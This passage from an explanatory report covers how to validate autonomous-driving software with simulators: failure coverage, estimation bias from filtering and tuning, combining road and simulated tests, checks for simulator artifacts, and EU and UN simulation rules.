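The researchers pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped them into clusters by features such as the car's top speed, its hardest braking and its smallest distance from other road users. SimFusion's 100% coverage therefore means that it found every cluster that any of these methods found, but Autoware Mini may also fail during a cut-in in ways that none of them found. If another method discovered a new type of failure, SimFusion's coverage would fall.

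Pooling also favors methods that find many failures, because a method's own failures help define the clusters. For Autoware Mini, three similar failures were enough to form a cluster. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found more than three times as many confirmed failures as high-fidelity testing, so its failures had more chances to form clusters and to fall into existing ones.

Some of the differences may also be very small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with totals of six clusters for the cut-in and nine for FrenetiX. If those totals are right, SimFusion led high-fidelity testing by only one cluster in each case.

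The researchers also measured how evenly the failures were spread over the clusters, on a scale where 100% is perfectly even. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion scored 43% and high-fidelity testing scored 80%. SimFusion reached more clusters, but a larger share of its failures fell into a few of them.

All the failures in the pool occurred in a high-fidelity simulator, but nobody checked them on a road. If an artifact in CARLA makes Autoware Mini fail, the resulting cluster raises the coverage of every method that finds it. SimFusion's figures are good evidence that it explores failures in CARLA and BeamNG more widely than the other methods do, but they don't show how many real defects it would find.

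### Fixing, deleting and tuning

Fixing spurious failures can make a car brake too readily. Autoware already overreacted in 81% of the cut-in cases in its licensing test, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

In the earlier example of a million scenarios, suppose the developer makes the car brake sooner and all 100 false failures disappear. The change doesn't fix the original defect, and on the road it causes 20 new rear-end crashes per million scenarios. If the simulated cars behind always brake in time, the simulator shows none of these crashes. Reported failures fall from 105 to 5, while real failures rise from 10 to 30.

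Deleting suspicious failures creates a different problem, because a filter that requires simulators to agree, as in MultiSim, also discards some real failures. If such a filter removes 99 of the 100 false failures and 2 of the 5 real ones, four failures remain, three of them real. The list is much more useful to engineers, but the failure rate calculated from it is 4 per million, less than half the true rate of 10.

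Filtering can still improve the estimate if the developer knows what it removes. After filtering, s is 0.3 and f is 1 per million, and the correction formula again gives 10 per million. The standard error falls from 20 to about 7 per million because far fewer false failures add noise. However, to measure s, the developer needs real failures from another source, including failures that the simulator missed.

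Fixing real failures also changes s. Suppose the developer repairs the causes of the 5 real failures that the simulator caught. The car now fails half as often, but the simulator can't detect any of the 5 failures per million that remain, so s has fallen from 0.5 to zero. If the developer keeps using the old value, the formula gives a failure rate of zero on average. So a simulator that was fairly good at finding failures in an early version of the car can be useless for estimating how many remain in a later one.

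Tuning on a fixed set of tests adds another bias. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of the software on the same 1,000 scenarios, and every version has a true failure rate of 2%. If the versions fail in different scenarios by chance, the best one will fail in only about 10 of the 1,000. It appears to halve the failure rate, although it is no safer than the others. This is the same selection effect as choosing the best of 1,000 simulated policies, but here it happens even with a perfect simulator.

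A new random sample of scenarios gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen version's failure rate in the simulator. If that version passes 1,000 new scenarios, the developer can be 95% confident that its simulated failure rate is below about 0.3%. Passing the 1,000 scenarios used for tuning doesn't support that conclusion. The study of Autoware's crash rate randomizes the other vehicles on every lap, partly to prevent developers from gaming the test. But new scenarios from the same simulator contain the same errors, so they don't protect against software that has adapted to them.

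### Adding a few real tests

Real-world tests can show how far off a simulator's failure rate is. Zhao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) end in a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The simulator fails this check because the confidence is only 83%, and more simulated runs don't raise it to 95%. An improved simulator with a near-miss rate of 2.9% passes.

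The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the simulated near-miss rate. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%, and a check that allows a difference of 2 percentage points can't make the road estimate as precise as the simulated one. Zhao and colleagues note that the check also becomes weak when failures are so rare that the road sample contains none.

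A more direct approach uses the real tests to correct the simulated average. The developer runs some scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and many more in simulation only:

estimate = average of all simulation-only results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenarios

If simulated cars keep an average distance of 9 meters from other traffic, and real cars come half a meter closer in the paired scenarios, the estimate is 8.5 meters. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms and needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similar confidence intervals. A poor simulator makes the intervals wider but still valid, provided the paired scenarios are a random sample of the situations the robot will face.

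Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a related method on real cars at NVIDIA. It multiplies the simulated results by a coefficient that is smaller when they predict the real ones poorly. With n paired drives and k drives in simulation only, the variance of the estimate is

(variance from real drives alone) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. For the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, ρ was 0.995. With 138 paired drives and 781 simulated ones, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

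The method depends heavily on that correlation. For a four-legged robot, ρ was only 0.07 and the simulator barely helped. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real results from the simulated ones and the robot's commands, which raised ρ to 0.62. But the training used 50 of the 200 paired tests, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

Closest distance is also much easier to estimate than a crash rate, because every drive produces a distance and almost none produces a crash. If none of the 138 paired drives includes a crash, on the road or in simulation, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's crash rate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare dangers. They also assume that the drives are a random sample, but developers often collect more data on difficult situations.

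In the example of a million scenarios, the correlation ρ between real and simulated failures is only 0.15, so ρ² is about 0.02. By the formula, even unlimited simulation would replace only about 2% of the real tests. Removing every spurious failure would raise ρ² to 0.5 and cut the number of real tests in half. But at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a developer needs a million real scenarios to observe about ten failures, so 500,000 real tests would remain.

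## What checks separate simulator artifacts from real results?

An engineer reviewing a simulated crash must decide whether to fix the driving system, fix the simulator or drop the case. It makes sense to start with checks that need only computing time, since track time is scarce. The order also matters because an artifact left in the scenario can make later checks unreliable.

### Checking a reported failure

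Suppose a failure search reports that the ego vehicle hit a delivery van at 39 km/h. Both vehicles had been traveling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) in neighboring lanes when the van crossed the lane line 14 meters ahead of the ego vehicle and immediately braked to a stop. The ego vehicle began to brake 1.1 seconds later.

The engineers first run the scenario 20 more times without changing anything, and the ego vehicle hits the van in 19 of them. This rules out a rare glitch but not an error present in every run. If the results had varied more, the engineers could have replaced the driving software with a replay of the recorded steering and braking commands. If the ego vehicle's path still varied, the simulator's motion calculations would be at fault. Otherwise, the variation would have come from the driving software, its timing or its sensor data.

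Next, the engineers inspect the trace, the recording of everything that moved. A vehicle should travel about as far between two frames as its speed implies. On a dry road, its braking and sideways acceleration should stay below about 8 m/s². The van brakes at 12 m/s², which ordinary tires can't provide. The engineers limit its braking to 8 m/s² and rerun the scenario. The ego vehicle still hits the van, but at 23 km/h. A program can apply the same limits to every run, including passing runs that nobody would otherwise inspect. However, a clean trace shows only that the motion was possible. A real van driver might never brake like that, and the sensor data may still be wrong.

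The engineers then vary the simulator's settings and compare distances as well as whether the vehicles crash. Both vehicles now brake equally hard from the same speed, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of 15 m/s × 1.1 s = 16.5 meters and is 2.5 meters short. The simulator's 0.1-second time step can delay braking by up to 1.5 meters of travel, which is less than the shortfall, so a shorter step can't prevent the crash. Lower friction can't prevent it either, because it lengthens both stopping distances by the same amount. But the vehicles don't collide if the van brakes at less than about 6.8 m/s² and the ego vehicle can still brake at 8 m/s², so the failure requires hard braking by the van.

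If a tiny change in the time step had moved the ego vehicle by several meters, the engineers would suspect a numerical error. A change in the test result alone is weaker evidence, since a small change can turn any near miss into a crash. Varying the settings also can't expose an error that no setting controls. Here, none of the changes tested the 1.1-second delay, which could come from slow driving software or from simulated LiDAR data that made the van hard to detect.

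The fourth check is whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. UN rules similarly require the whole system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. Suppose the company's reference driver starts to brake after 0.75 seconds. That driver covers 11.25 meters before braking and stops 2.75 meters behind the van, so the ego vehicle should have avoided the crash. With the van's original braking of 12 m/s², the reference driver would also have crashed, so engineers who had skipped the trace inspection would have judged the crash unavoidable and missed a real defect.

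This check depends heavily on the reference driver, since anyone who takes longer than 0.93 seconds hits the van. It also can't show whether the crash is an artifact, because an avoidable crash may still result from a simulated sensor that detects vans too late.

To test whether the first simulator's sensor model caused the delay and the crash, the engineers run the scenario in a second simulator with a different LiDAR model. The ego vehicle brakes after 1.0 seconds and still hits the van, at 14 km/h. The first simulator's sensor model may therefore explain some of the delay, but probably not the crash. However, both simulators run the driving software on a slower computer than the car's, so they may share an error.

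Cut-ins are common and the crash could injure someone, so the company pays for a track test with a soft, van-shaped target on a motorized platform. The real car starts to brake after 0.85 to 1.05 seconds and hits the target in six of ten runs. The defect is real, although the simulators exaggerated it. The 95% confidence interval for the crash rate in this staged maneuver is 26% to 88%, but the test provides little evidence of how often the car would crash in traffic.

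Ten passes on the track would not have proved that the crash was an artifact. A car that fails one run in four has about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row, and a foam target may reflect LiDAR pulses differently from a steel van. Staged runs also never match the planned speeds and distances exactly, so the engineers should enter the measured values into the simulator and compare each track run with its own simulation. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a validation process for Volvo Cars' in-house simulator that uses a representative subset of scenarios and a method for synchronizing track runs.

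### Checking a learned policy

A policy that exploits its simulator's errors may never produce a crash for engineers to investigate. Its developers need tests that a good driver would pass but such a policy would fail.

An easy first check is to test the policy with a different traffic model. If its score drops, the policy may have exploited the original model, or the new traffic may be harder for every planner. To distinguish these, developers should also test a planner that wasn't trained with either traffic model. Distelzweig and colleagues did this with a rule-based planner when they tested their self-play policy. A policy that passes may still depend on something both traffic models share, such as drivers who never run a stop sign.

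The developers can then remove cues that the policy might be misusing, for example by blanking the camera images or hiding the target points along the route. If the driving hardly changes, the policy wasn't using that input much. If it gets much worse, the reason may only be that the network has never received a blank image before. A better test keeps the cue but makes it misleading, for example by shifting the target points half a lane to the left while leaving the road as it is. A car that moves left with them is following the points instead of the lane. NVIDIA's MAPA test used the same principle, with recordings made near opposite edges of a lane. Such tests cover only the cues that somebody has thought to check.

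A held-out simulator, which the developers have never used for training or tuning, can reveal that a policy relies on cues nobody suspected. comma.ai's MetaDrive test is a good example. RAD's held-out scenes are a weaker check because they came from the same reconstruction method as its training scenes. A low score in a new simulator doesn't prove that the policy exploited the old one, because it may just fail to recognize unfamiliar images.

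Once developers use a held-out simulator's results to choose between versions, it no longer counts as held out, because the optimizer's curse inflates the chosen version's score. That version then needs to be tested in another simulator.

The last check compares how the simulated and road scores change over several versions of the policy. NVIDIA's PilotNet team noticed its problem this way in 2019. A constant gap between the two scores matters less, because it can leave the ranking of versions unchanged.

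Crashes are too rare for comparing simulated and real trends across software versions, so developers have to use more frequent events, such as interventions by a safety driver. If safety drivers intervene about once every 100 kilometers and a new version needs 20% more interventions, developers have to drive each version about 21,000 kilometers for a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the simulated and real trends go in opposite directions, developers should stop tuning on the simulated score, but the comparison doesn't identify which artifact is responsible. Even if the trends match, a rare danger could be getting worse while ordinary driving improves.

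### Training in many versions of the simulator

Developers can also discourage exploitation during training through domain randomization. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with randomly chosen settings such as friction, lighting and sensor noise. The policy's score is its average over all versions, so a trick that works in only a few raises the score very little.

In the earlier crosswalk example, policy B started braking 15 meters before the crosswalk at 50 km/h and beat policy A, which started at 22 meters, because the simulated car could always brake at 8 m/s². Suppose each training run instead draws the braking limit evenly from 4 to 9 m/s². Policy B now enters the crosswalk in about half of the runs and policy A in 8%. With a heavy enough penalty for entering the crosswalk, training would favor braking from about 24 meters, which is enough for the weakest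 brakes in the range but about twice the distance needed on a dry road. A wide range leads to this excess caution unless the policy can estimate how slippery the road is and adjust.

If training varies the simulator's maximum braking deceleration, the range has to include the real value. If it runs only from 6 to 9 m/s², a policy can start braking about 16 meters from the crosswalk and stop in time in every training run. On a wet road, where the real limit is 5 m/s², the car slides about 3 meters into the crosswalk. Every version of the simulator overestimates braking on the wet road, so averaging over the versions can't correct the error.

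In the example of choosing the best of 1,000 policies, policy quality and simulator error had equal variance, so error made up half of the winning score. The table shows error's share when developers average each policy's score over several versions of the simulator. The last column assumes that half of the error variance is common to every version.

| Simulator versions | Error's share, all errors independent | Error's share, half of the variance shared |
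|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 34% |
| No limit | 0% | 33% |

Using more than ten versions of a simulator hardly helps when they all share the same errors. Versions of a driving simulator share many errors because developers usually create them by randomizing existing settings. For instance, changing the brightness of a warped image doesn't remove the leaning poles that show how far the car has drifted. Varying the speeds of cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) doesn't produce a driver who fails to brake.

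The evidence for randomization in driving is encouraging but indirect. NVIDIA's team varied the camera position alongside other changes, and the *REAP* parking study measured the benefit of its random camera changes only in simulation. GIGAFLOW's policy, which trained among randomly varied drivers, handled unfamiliar traffic better than Distelzweig and colleagues' policy, which trained without them. But the two policies also differed in size and other aspects of training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of randomization.

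Randomization can even add an artifact. In the 1990s, a lamp-seeking robot controller came to depend on the extra noise in its simulation.

### What regulators require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's current approval rules for automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking but left the principles for simulation evidence unchanged. Those principles cover most of the checks above.

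| Check | Related EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Models with random elements must allow an exact rerun |
| Inspect the trace | The manufacturer must run consistency checks where the data allow, and explore inputs widely enough to find unrealistic behavior |
| Vary the settings | The manufacturer must estimate numerical errors and identify the parameters that affect results most |
| Judge whether the crash was avoidable | Cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions |
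| Use another simulator | The manufacturer must quantify the effect of its modeling assumptions, for example by comparing different models |
| Test physically | The manufacturer must compare the simulator with the real world, and the authority may run its own physical tests |
| Use a simulator kept out of training and tuning | None |

The manufacturer sets its own accuracy threshold and must justify it. It must also trace how uncertainty in the models affects the results, and add safety margins if that uncertainty makes them necessary.

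No clause in these principles covers a driving system that was optimized in the same simulator used to evaluate it. The closest one requires manufacturers to consider how strongly simulated results influence the driving system when they decide how closely to scrutinize a simulation tool. An authority could reasonably count training as a strong influence and insist on a full assessment. But that assessment compares the simulator with reality only in scenarios the manufacturer has selected, and the policy may have learned to rely on errors in other scenarios. The duty to look for unrealistic behavior would be a better defense if manufacturers did this with the trained policy driving.

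The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two forms, and neither binds manufacturers automatically. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The parallel global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country writes it into national law. Countries that have signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin that process, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

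The UN's draft global regulation makes demands similar to the EU's. Manufacturers have to document their simulators' limits, assumptions and numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article Elliot London wrote for the simulator company rFpro, where he is an engineer. The draft doesn't require a particular level of fidelity. The text submitted for the June vote included the amendment on documenting each toolchain's scope and limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. London lists no requirement to keep the simulator that trains a system separate from the one that tests it.

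More detailed guidance is still in draft. GlobalAutoRegs records that UN guidelines on automated driving were the basis for draft provisions on simulation credibility in 2024. The UN forum may adopt a new document in March 2027 on how to interpret the finished rules, including those on simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Much will depend on individual assessors, because the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

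In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards body, suggested that assessors could request scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the ones already tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would help against software tuned to a fixed list of tests. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission proposed explanatory text that month that would allow an assessor's confirmatory tests to be virtual. If the assessor ran them in the simulator used to train the policy, a policy that exploits the simulator's errors could pass again, even in new scenarios.

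UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case, in which the developer uses evidence to argue that the product is acceptably safe. The argument has to cover the tools that produced the evidence, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. An assessor could therefore challenge a safety case if the developer used one simulator for both training and testing, and the outcome would depend on the developer's argument.

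In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through companies' processes for developing, validating and changing their models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid product-specific AI tests and the need to re-approve model updates. A company's process could require every update to pass in a held-out simulator. Otherwise, a retrained policy could start exploiting a different simulator error after approval, and the manufacturer might have no test that would reveal it.
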